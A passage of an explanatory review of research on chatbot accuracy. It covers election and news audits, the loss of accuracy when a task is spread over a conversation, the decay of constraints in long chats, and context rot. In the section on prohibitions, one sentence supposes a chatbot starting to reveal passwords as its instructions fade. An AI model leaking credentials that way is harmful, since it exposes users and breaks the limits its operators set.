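The Arizona deadline also shows that the newest rule doesn't always apply. The new deadline comes from a temporary law for the 2024 to 2026 election cycles, so pages with the old deadline may become correct again unless legislators extend the law.

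In Ohio, the best model got 83% of the questions fully right and the worst got 30%, which suggests that the information was available but some models used it badly. They often gave a simple rule when the right answer depended on the voter's circumstances.

GPT-5.5 did best overall, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. In the medical test, outdated documents had overturned 89% of its correct answers, so a model that is easily misled in an experiment won't necessarily be wrong often in use. GPT-5.5 may have done well partly because of its choice of sources, as 95% of its citations were to government sites. But Gemini 3.5 Flash came close, with 84% of its answers accurate and complete, and only 38% of its citations were to such sites.

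### News questions and daily repetition

Chatbots also get news wrong mainly because they fail to find the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the four best chatbots answered more than 90% of questions about recent news correctly. More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot missed the relevant source or used one that gave different facts. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an account of the same audit, adds that the chatbots relied heavily on English-language sites even for news in other languages, and cited English Wikipedia most often.

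Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them. By contrast, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact fact-checks. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. This was an easy form of search because the summaries came from articles that had already checked such claims, but the result confirms that models can use the right page once they have it.

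A chatbot may also find the right answer one day and not the next. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The answers to many questions were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an error that a newer page wouldn't necessarily fix.

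In a handful of cases, a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers. An audit that asks each question once can easily miss this. If a chatbot gives an outdated answer on one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of recording it as correct, while 70 daily tests would catch about seven errors. Daily tests also help narrow down the cause. If the answer changes while the rule and the model stay the same, the difference must come from the search results, randomness in the model's choice of words, or some other change to the product.

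The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the largest study of news answers with the BBC in October 2025 and was still citing it in July 2026. Twenty-two media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Some were outdated. DW, which took part in the study, reports that a chatbot named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

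### Why the error rates cannot be compared

The 45% figure for news questions and the 12% figure for election questions are not comparable rates of wrong answers, because each depends on what counts as an error. In the EBU study, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, which could include correct answers without a proper source. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, but also sourcing faults in 72%. In the election study, the error rate in English is 29% if incomplete answers count as errors and 12% if they don't.

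Similar error rates in election audits can measure different things. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes another audit, which tested seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 12% in the June study. But errors in only 5.9% of answers were judged capable of misleading a voter, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues judged that all 12% could mislead. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the NPR report's findings.

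The choice of questions matters just as much. Imagine a chatbot that gets 2% of questions about unchanged rules wrong and 40% of questions about recently changed ones. If $c$ is the share of changed rules in a test, its error rate is

$$E=0.40\,c+0.02\,(1-c)$$

The same chatbot makes errors in about 6% of its answers on a test where one rule in ten has changed, and in 21% on a test where half of the rules have changed.

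The wording of a question can affect whether an answer includes a relevant detail. Voters in Utah should write four digits of an identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can still check the signature if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by post mentioned it.

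Ranking models within one audit is safer because they all answered the same questions. But the June study ran each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. It also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may give different answers from the public apps.

Repeating an audit doesn't always show whether a product has improved, because the form of its answers can change too. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that in early February 2026, midway through the study, Google's AI search began replacing written summaries with lists of links, more so for election questions than for others. A list of links can't misstate a deadline, but voters still have to find the date themselves.

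## Why accuracy falls when a task is spread over a conversation

The election and news audits put each question to a chatbot in a single message. In everyday use, people often begin with a rough request and add details as they think of them. The traveller in Chicago might ask which documents she needs for Brazil, then mention her daughter, and then give their travel dates. By her last message, the model has the same information as if she had sent it all at once, but it is more likely to get the answer wrong.

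### The same task in one message and in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks with checkable answers from existing tests and split each instruction into pieces that a user might send one at a time. The study first appeared in May 2025 and won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in April 2026. According to Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee discussed the age of the models tested but considered the conclusions still relevant.

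In one of the maths problems, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, and the value of the house rises by 150%. The task is to calculate his profit. In the conversation version, the user says a friend has sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever suited the conversation. The model under test could answer any number of times, and only its best answer counted. When it received the whole instruction in one message, it had a single try, so the scoring favoured the conversations. Laban and colleagues ran six tasks ten times each on 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

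| Task | Whole instruction in one message | Pieces joined in one message | Pieces over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97 | 89 | 73 |
| Database queries | 93 | 87 | 46 |
| Actions (calls to other software) | 95 | 99 | 63 |
| Captions for tables | 55 | 54 | 29 |
| School maths | 92 | 90 | 71 |
| Summaries with citations | 27 | 27 | 13 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when a task was spread over a conversation than when it was given in one message. This is a relative fall, so a score of 90 would drop to about 55.

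The middle column is a control that lists the same pieces as the conversations, but in one message. Scores there averaged 95% of the original, so cutting up and rewording the instructions explains little of the fall. Length doesn't explain it either, because most of the tasks needed fewer than 8,000 tokens, far fewer than these models can read.

Revealing one detail per message may seem unnatural, so Laban and colleagues also divided 31 of the more complex instructions into two to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight, so most of the increase came from the first split.

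### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model can no longer do a task or because it does the task well on some runs and badly on others. To separate these, Laban and colleagues calculated three figures from the scores on repeated runs of the same instruction. $P$ is the average. Aptitude, $A$, is the 90th percentile, roughly the score of a very good run. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap between a very good run and a very bad one:

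$$U = \text{90th percentile} - \text{10th percentile}$$

In this invented example, a model writes the same summary ten times under each condition.

| | Ten scores, lowest to highest | $P$ | $A$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 15 |
| In pieces | 20, 20, 35, 45, 50, 60, 75, 85, 95, 95 | 58 | 95 | 75 |

The average falls by 30 points even though the best runs are as good as before. The real results were similar but less extreme. Aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71, and unreliability rose from 13 points to 50. Models that were more reliable than others with a single message were hardly more reliable than them over a conversation.

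However, answers in four of the six tasks were either right or wrong, which makes aptitude a generous measure for them. A model that succeeds in two of ten runs has a 90th percentile score of 100, the same as a model that always succeeds. A high aptitude over a conversation therefore shows that the model can still sometimes find the right answer, but not that its ability is almost intact.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduced unreliability much less in conversations than with a single message. Even at a temperature of zero, unreliability was about 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Slight randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change every message after it.

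### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

Laban and colleagues think that models fill in missing details with assumptions, give a complete answer too early, and then keep relying on that answer after the user supplies the real details. If the user in the house problem mentions the rise in value before the repairs, a model that answers immediately will report a profit of $120,000 and have to correct it to $70,000 when the user mentions the repairs. If tests and training reward guessing, we would expect the early answer, but not the failure to revise it.

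On the code and maths tasks, models scored 31 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison doesn't prove that answering early lowered the scores, because the instructions that prompt a quick answer may also be harder.

The answers also got longer with each attempt, as if the models were adding to old answers instead of starting again. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer when they came from a conversation. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents in each message, models cited documents from the middle messages less often. After eight messages, 20% of citations were to documents from the last message and only 8% to documents from the second.

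The remedies that Laban and colleagues tried give better evidence about the cause. They tested two models on four of the tasks:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction in one message | 93 | 87 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 91 | 84 |
| Pieces over a conversation | 59 | 50 |
| Conversation, then a restatement of every piece | 77 | 67 |
| Conversation, with earlier pieces repeated in each message | 65 | 62 |

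GPT-4o scored 91 with the joined message alone, but 77 when the same list of pieces was restated at the end of a conversation. The main difference is that the restatement comes after the model's own earlier answers. It also comes with a note that those answers were wrong. This suggests that earlier answers lower accuracy even when the model has the complete request.

Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average score by only one point. Reasoning models did no better than others. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong. Users can first ask the model to collect everything they have told it into one instruction, then paste that into the new conversation.

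### Whether the model misjudges the request

A different diagnosis appeared in February 2026. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can still do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. If a user responds to a wrong answer by simply adding another detail, for example, a model may take this as approval of the answer. They express the idea as

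$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

where $C$ is the conversation, $I$ a possible request and $R$ the reply. Suppose a model solves 95% of the requests it understands but identifies the right one in only half of its conversations. If the wrong interpretations never lead to the right answer, it will succeed about 48% of the time.

If this account is right, restating the request should help, so Liu and colleagues placed a second model between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and writes a complete request, which the assistant then answers. It follows rules that another model derived from five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with a successful single message. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

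| Task | One message | In pieces | In pieces, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83% | 39% | 69% |
| Database | 96% | 49% | 65% |
| Actions | 90% | 36% | 76% |
| Maths | 95% | 70% | 81% |
| Average | 91% | 49% | 73% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for the single-message average, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

Rewriting recovered a little over half of the loss. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average by 20 points, while the Mem0 memory system, which retrieves facts from earlier messages, raised it by only three. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models retained the facts but couldn't apply them. They had arranged the pieces in a logical order, so jumbling can't explain the fall.

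These results don't settle which diagnosis is right, because rewriting both clarifies the request and removes the assistant's earlier replies from its input. One of the derived rules tells the rewriting model to ignore those replies. Laban and colleagues would therefore also expect the gain. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the assistant the rewritten request along with its earlier replies, or the user's original messages without them.

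Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model could recover. This may be true of real users, but in this test the user has revealed every piece by the end of each conversation, and models do well when they read the same pieces in one message.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, reports experiments on newer models that bear on this dispute. In the test conversations, the user reveals details gradually, changes a detail, or switches to a related task. Every conversation ends with the original task, so an existing test can check the final answer. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

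| | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details changed | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 88% | 65% | 62% | 82% |

When details were revealed gradually, GPT-5.5 scored only a few points lower in maths and database queries, but much lower in web research. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so its small differences could easily be due to chance.

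Tack and colleagues also asked the older GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted in the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time after two revealed details and 82% after two switches of task. Misjudging the request therefore seems to be a problem when users change tasks, but not when they only add details to a simple one. After a switch of task, correctly restating the current request before each reply raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the whole request came in one message. The remaining gap fits the view that old material in the conversation lowers accuracy even when the current request is stated correctly.

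### Proposals that the user rejects

Users also suggest changes and then change their minds. The model then has to distinguish requirements that are still active from conditions that the user only mentioned, rejected or replaced. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a test of this called Intent-Eval, which uses 414 code, database, maths and action tasks from the study by Laban and colleagues.

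In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds, and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends

$$4\times 50\times \$1.50=\$300$$

In two versions, the user mentions the four bags, then suggests that the chef bought two and asks whether this makes sense. The answer is still $300 if the user then tells the model to ignore the revision, but becomes $150 if the user accepts it. In a third version, the user instead asks two neutral questions, such as how the number of bags enters the calculation, and the answer stays $300. In all three, the user gives the weight and the price only afterwards.

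The table shows average accuracy for eight models, which range from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

| | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| With two neutral clarifications | not tested | 51.0% |
| With a change proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| With a change proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Most of the fall comes from spreading the task over a conversation, which lowers accuracy by 36 points. A rejected proposal lowers it by another 8. The rejected proposal lowers accuracy by almost as much when the whole exchange is in one message, so models can confuse rejected and active requirements even without a long conversation.

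Some errors clearly show this confusion. In one task, two people each complete 20 jobs, one at $0.80 per job and the other at $0.50, so their pay differs by $6. The user proposed raising the higher rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered $8.

Chen and colleagues measured how common such errors were by looking at tasks that a model had solved in the original conversation but failed after a rejected proposal. The rejected content appeared in 60% of the failed replies. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because their software searched the whole reply and would also have counted a sentence that correctly set the proposal aside.

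Repetition lowered accuracy further. In a longer version of the test with four of the models, four rounds of neutral questions lowered accuracy by 8 points, and four rejected proposals lowered it by 21. Laban and colleagues' advice to start again with one clean message therefore seems especially useful after a user has considered several options.

Some odd results don't show in the averages. Neutral questions lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on code from 88% to 58%, but a rejected proposal lowered it only to 81%. It is hard to see why neutral questions would lower accuracy more, unless they affected the form of the final reply.

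### Why so many models score about 40% on database tasks

Seven of the eight models had suspiciously similar results on the database tasks when these were spread over a conversation. They solved between 36% and 43% of the 107 tasks, and five of them solved either 45 or 46. When each task was given in a single message, the same seven models solved between 86% and 99%.

Accuracy may fall because models all tend to answer before they have the details they need. Laban and colleagues found that in database tasks, models nearly always write a query in response to the first message. In one task, the user first asks for large stores, and only later explains that a large store is one with more products than average. A model that responds to the first message with a query has to guess what "large" means, and may have to rewrite the whole query after each new detail.

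The test's set-up probably contributes as well, because Intent-Eval scores only the final reply. If the last detail is that the order of the results doesn't matter, a model that has already written the right query might reply that nothing needs to change, and could then get no credit. But this can't be the main reason, because the 15 older models in the original study got only 22% to 51% on database tasks even though any of their attempts could count.

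The pieces themselves may be part of the problem, since both studies use the same ones. Laban and colleagues showed that older models can solve the tasks when the pieces are in one message. Intent-Eval didn't test this, because its single messages use the original wording. GPT-5.5 lost little accuracy in the experiments by Tack and colleagues, which suggests that a score near 40% isn't inevitable, although those conversations used different database tasks and fewer messages.

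Training results are consistent with this. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 26B on example conversations with correct final answers, its accuracy rose from 42% to 62% on database tasks and from 40% to 85% on actions. The model may have learned to follow conversations better, but it may also have learned what kind of final reply the test expects. Anyone with the failed replies could check how many contain a correct query that the scoring missed.

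Until someone does, 55.4% is a poor estimate of how often these models succeed in ordinary conversations. Comparisons between versions of the same conversation are safer, because a flaw in the set-up would affect every version, though not necessarily equally. The code results are also more encouraging, as GPT-5.6 Luna solved 96% of the tasks when each was given in one message and 93% when it was spread over a conversation.

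### Conversations with real patients

All these experiments use simulated users, and it isn't clear whether this overstates or understates the problem. Laban and colleagues think their test understates it, because their simulated user always supplies every detail in the end and never gives up or misunderstands a term. But a real user would often object to a wrong answer, whereas the simulated one usually moves on to the next detail. Intent-Eval instructs its simulated user to be lazy and never ask questions.

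In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used questions from real people instead. They collected 2,437 conversations from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified health professionals for advice, and tested five models on 238 of them. Each model received the patient's questions in order and could see its own earlier replies. GPT-4o graded the answers against the professional's replies, giving 100 for a correct answer, 50 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

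| Model | Opening question | First follow-up | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 |

All five models got worse, as the simulations would suggest. But the follow-ups are different questions from the opening one and may simply be harder. Munnangi and Savage tested this by replacing the models' earlier replies with the professionals' answers. If the models' own mistakes had caused the fall, their scores should have recovered. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less than four points at the second follow-up, and GPT-5's score fell further, from 59 to 50. The researchers conclude that harder questions account for most of the decline.

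GPT-5's further drop may have another cause. The professionals' answers average 62 words and GPT-5's average 386, so a model that imitated the short replies in its context might leave out warnings the grader was looking for. Also, patients in the ordinary version were responding to a professional's answer, not the model's, so some of their follow-ups may have made little sense.

After a wrong answer, GPT-5 got the next question wrong 39% of the time, compared with 6% after a correct one. One error may lead to another, but difficult medical cases would produce the same pattern. The study confirms that real follow-up questions get worse answers, which matters to patients whatever the reason. It provides little evidence that the conversation itself causes the errors. Testing that would require giving a model the same follow-up question with all the relevant details in one message.

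### Training a model to match its own single-message answers

If a model can solve a task from one message, its own single-message answer can serve as the example to learn from. This approach, known as self-distillation, needs no stronger model to act as a teacher. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, describe a version with two stages. They first fine-tune a model on conversations in which it waits or asks for the missing details, and answers only when it has them all. The second stage works as follows:

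1. A fixed copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the complete task in one message and writes an answer.
2. The model in training, the student, goes through the same task as a conversation, including its own earlier replies.
3. At each token of the teacher's answer, software compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token.
4. An algorithm adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

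The measure of distance between the two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Suppose that in the onion problem the teacher gives "300" a probability of 0.9 and "150" a probability of 0.1, while the student, misled by the rejected proposal, gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is about 0.15. It falls to zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

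Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had lost at least 31% of their accuracy on maths tasks when the tasks were spread over a conversation. After this training, they reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. This is strong evidence that the models already had the ability, and contradicts the claim that training can't close the gap. However, the training conversations were constructed in the same way as the test conversations, so the gains might be smaller with real users.

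*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the replies in the middle of a conversation. The teacher model is given the user's messages so far but not the trained model's replies, so it can't inherit mistakes from them. Across four kinds of task, this training raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy over a conversation from 53% to 66%, and changed its accuracy with one message by at most 2.3 points on any task. The gain supports the idea that a model's earlier replies make its later ones less accurate, but the method also trains the final answer against the complete task, which could account for part of the gain.

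A model can also learn to wait without a teacher. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers and for abstaining when it can't yet answer. The abstention rate rose from 34% to 73%, and performance over a conversation rose from 63% to 75%. Rewarding a model for waiting seems to reduce errors in conversations too, as Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing would predict.

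Errors that follow a rejected proposal are harder to fix. Chen and colleagues, who created Intent-Eval, adapted self-distillation so that the teacher reads the version of the task the user settled on. In the onion example, that version has four bags if the user rejected the proposal and two if the user accepted it. The method raised average accuracy over a conversation by 11 points for four models. With rejected proposals, though, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, and Qwen3 8B's accuracy on maths tasks of this kind fell from 38% to 23%.

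The method also needs a complete statement of the final task, which the test supplies. In a natural conversation the user may never give one, so developers would first have to work out which requirements still applied.

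## Why earlier instructions lose their hold in long conversations

Some requirements apply to every later answer. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports a conversation in which the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product that costs more than $50. Eight turns later, the model recommended $349 headphones. In another conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to give every response as a numbered list of exactly three items, but six turns later it added a caveat outside the list.

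Prohibitions seem to weaken more than other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on instructions to do something and instructions not to. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it followed the positive instructions every time. A company that only checked whether its chatbot still added a required disclaimer could therefore miss that it had started revealing passwords.

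### Fifty turns with changing instructions

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The users' constraints came from real chats, and most concern form or style, such as a ban on pronouns. Another model judged whether each response satisfied every constraint still active. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last, both on average across 11 models and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

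| Constraints | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, set at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, set at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% partly reflects the added constraints, since these conversations begin with one and end with three. The 38% is a fairer measure of the effect of conversation length, because the number of constraints stays the same throughout. In a separate check, the judge wrongly failed about 12% of compliant answers, so even a perfect model might score only about 68% ($0.88^3$) with three constraints. These errors make the absolute scores too low, but they don't explain why the scores fall over time.

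The random condition is closest to an ordinary chat, and deleted instructions don't explain the models' failures there. When a conversation outgrew a model's context limit, the researchers' software dropped the oldest messages, which could have included a constraint set at the start. But every active requirement in the random condition was at most 15 turns old, so it was still in the model's context.

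When a new constraint replaced an old one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so models can follow a new instruction late in a conversation. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start, perhaps because the context now contained many replies written under earlier constraints.

### How small risks add up

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) reports a much steeper fall on puzzles about schedules, seating plans and logic grids. Each turn adds one to three conditions, such as that Bob can't come on Tuesday, and the model has to give a complete arrangement that satisfies all the conditions so far. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth, with software checking each answer and giving the model up to two more tries. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-8B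 fell from 72% to 6%.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a model keeps each of $n$ conditions with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it keeps all of them with probability

$$P=p^n$$

A model that meets each condition 95% of the time will meet all conditions in a set of ten only about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$.

The same reasoning applies to Kawada's results. If every turn adds the same risk as the first, gpt-oss-120b should be right about 48% of the time at turn ten ($0.93^{10}$), and Qwen3-8B about 4% ($0.72^{10}$). The measured figures are 40% and 6%. A constant risk per turn therefore accounts for most of the fall, without models getting worse at keeping any single condition. The calculation is rough because the conditions in a puzzle interact.

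Kawada attributes the errors to forgetting. After the repair attempts, 98% to 100% of the remaining wrong answers broke a condition on the software's running list, although the list contained no contradiction. But in a separate test without repair, giving the models that list at every turn changed their accuracy by between −3 and +2.5 percentage points. If they had simply lost track of the conditions, the list should have helped more. Kawada suggests that the list's length cancelled out some of the benefit. The models may also often have had all the conditions available but been unable to find an arrangement that satisfied a dozen of them at once.

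Language models have trouble following many instructions at once, even in a single message. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o was given ten instructions and followed all of them only about 15% of the time.

Their own experiment shows that models don't always lose early information in a long conversation. They gave models 12 facts or rules, then added hundreds of words of irrelevant or misleading text in every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after about 140 turns, and a DeepSeek model still did after 200. This was easier than following a constraint, because the models mostly had to restate the facts. They did this repeatedly, so a recent copy was always nearby.

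### Length or competing statements

Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows, well before the stated limit. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed part of the problem, which is that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input. The company Chroma coined the term in a July 2025 report on 18 leading models. Liu (2026) points out in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that such studies changed the length and the content of the input together, so they couldn't show which was responsible.

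In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that length itself makes models perform worse. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the description of a problem and the question about it. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the text of 970 out of 1,000 exam questions exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%.

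They then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2. Finally, they hid the filler from the model, so that only the distance between problem and question remained. With 30,000 hidden tokens, the two small models they tested still lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task. Larger commercial models mostly did better with the spaces. GPT-4o lost at most 7 points at that length, though a Claude model lost 68 on one test.

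The rival explanation starts from attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It gives every token in the context a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the relevant piece of text, the evidence, has the score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the evidence gets the share

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

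Suppose the evidence has a score of 5 and the context also contains 1,000 irrelevant tokens with a score of −3. The evidence keeps 75% of the attention:

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+1000\,e^{-3}}=\frac{148.4}{148.4+49.8}\approx 0.75$$

If the only other item also scores 5, the evidence's share is 50%. One item with a similar score can therefore reduce that share more than a thousand irrelevant tokens do. Length still has some effect in this formula, since 10,000 tokens with a score of −3 would leave the evidence with 23%. The size of this effect depends on how low the irrelevant tokens score.

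Liu tested this in November 2026 on five small models. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code at the end. With neutral filler, such as random words or a repeated sentence, four of the models stayed between 97% and 100% accurate at up to 4,000 tokens. The accuracy of one of those four hardly changed at up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the neutral filler with similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 tokens or more.

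The rival codes caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% when the similar sentences were all about other things, and between 25% and 52% when at least one gave another code for the river. Across all five models, the share of attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly a model did, while length explained at most 8%. Liu measured attention but didn't change it, so this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

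The low scores are also hard to interpret because nothing in the contexts indicates which code is right. A model facing one rival code can only guess, and will be right about half the time. The longest contexts contain about 50 rivals on average. The experiment shows that contradictions are far more harmful than length, but it does not show that a model would fail if it had a way to choose. In a real conversation, a user who changes a budget usually makes clear that the new figure replaces the old one.

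Other studies avoid this problem and found smaller effects in the same direction. *MUDDLE* (2026) found that gpt-5-mini lost slightly more accuracy with on-topic documents that lacked the answer than with random documents of equal length. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), accuracy depended on how confusable the distracting records were, even though their number and approximate length stayed the same. Gamage compared added text with meaningless padding of the same length in two models and attributed 62% to 100% of the decline to the text's content.

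Liu also questions the hidden filler that Du and colleagues used. At 32,000 tokens, hiding neutral filler cost one model 46 points in the code test, while leaving it visible cost nothing. Hiding text creates a long gap between positions that the model never met in training, so the result may reflect the strange gap, not the length. Blank spaces are unusual too, as Liu's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on exam questions show:

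| About 4,000 tokens of filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

This weakens the evidence from the two experiments that seemed to isolate length, but it doesn't explain the losses that Du and colleagues found with ordinary essays. Liu has no results for exam questions with visible filler beyond about 4,000 tokens.

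Both sides may be right about different tasks. Competing statements seem to matter most when a model has to find a fact, and length may still hurt when it has to reason with what it finds. Liu tested models with at most 3 billion parameters on one artificial task, and the strongest evidence from Du and colleagues comes from models with 7 and 8 billion. Neither study tested whether models keep following an instruction, which requires finding and applying it.

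### Long searches that end too early

In long web searches, context rot can look like a loss of persistence. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) studied four large open models. As a search grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer marked as uncertain, long before their context was full. This happened even on questions they answered correctly in most other attempts.

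The models stopped early more often when their context contained many failed attempts, even when the researchers compared searches of similar length. Harder questions would also produce more failed attempts, so this alone doesn't show that the failures discouraged further searching. Two experiments are more informative. When Xia and colleagues told GLM-4.7 to keep going, the share of searches on the BrowseComp test that ended this way hardly changed, from 58.2% to 57.8%. Clearing old material out of the context had a much larger effect:

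| Model and method | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, full context | 35% | 53% | 0% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5, regular summaries | 47% | 2% | 38% | 58 |
| Qwen3.5, separate sub-agents | 54% | 6% | 30% | 57 |
| GLM-4.7, full context | 34% | 58% | 0% | 28 |
| GLM-4.7, regular summaries | 49% | 1% | 42% | 63 |
| GLM-4.7, separate sub-agents | 44% | 4% | 43% | 66 |

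A sub-agent does part of the search in its own context and returns only a summary of what it found. Accuracy rose, but the models made more than twice as many tool calls, and many searches reached the limit of 100 turns without an answer. Some of the gain therefore came from searching for longer. Which method worked better also depended on the model.

### When the user changes the subject

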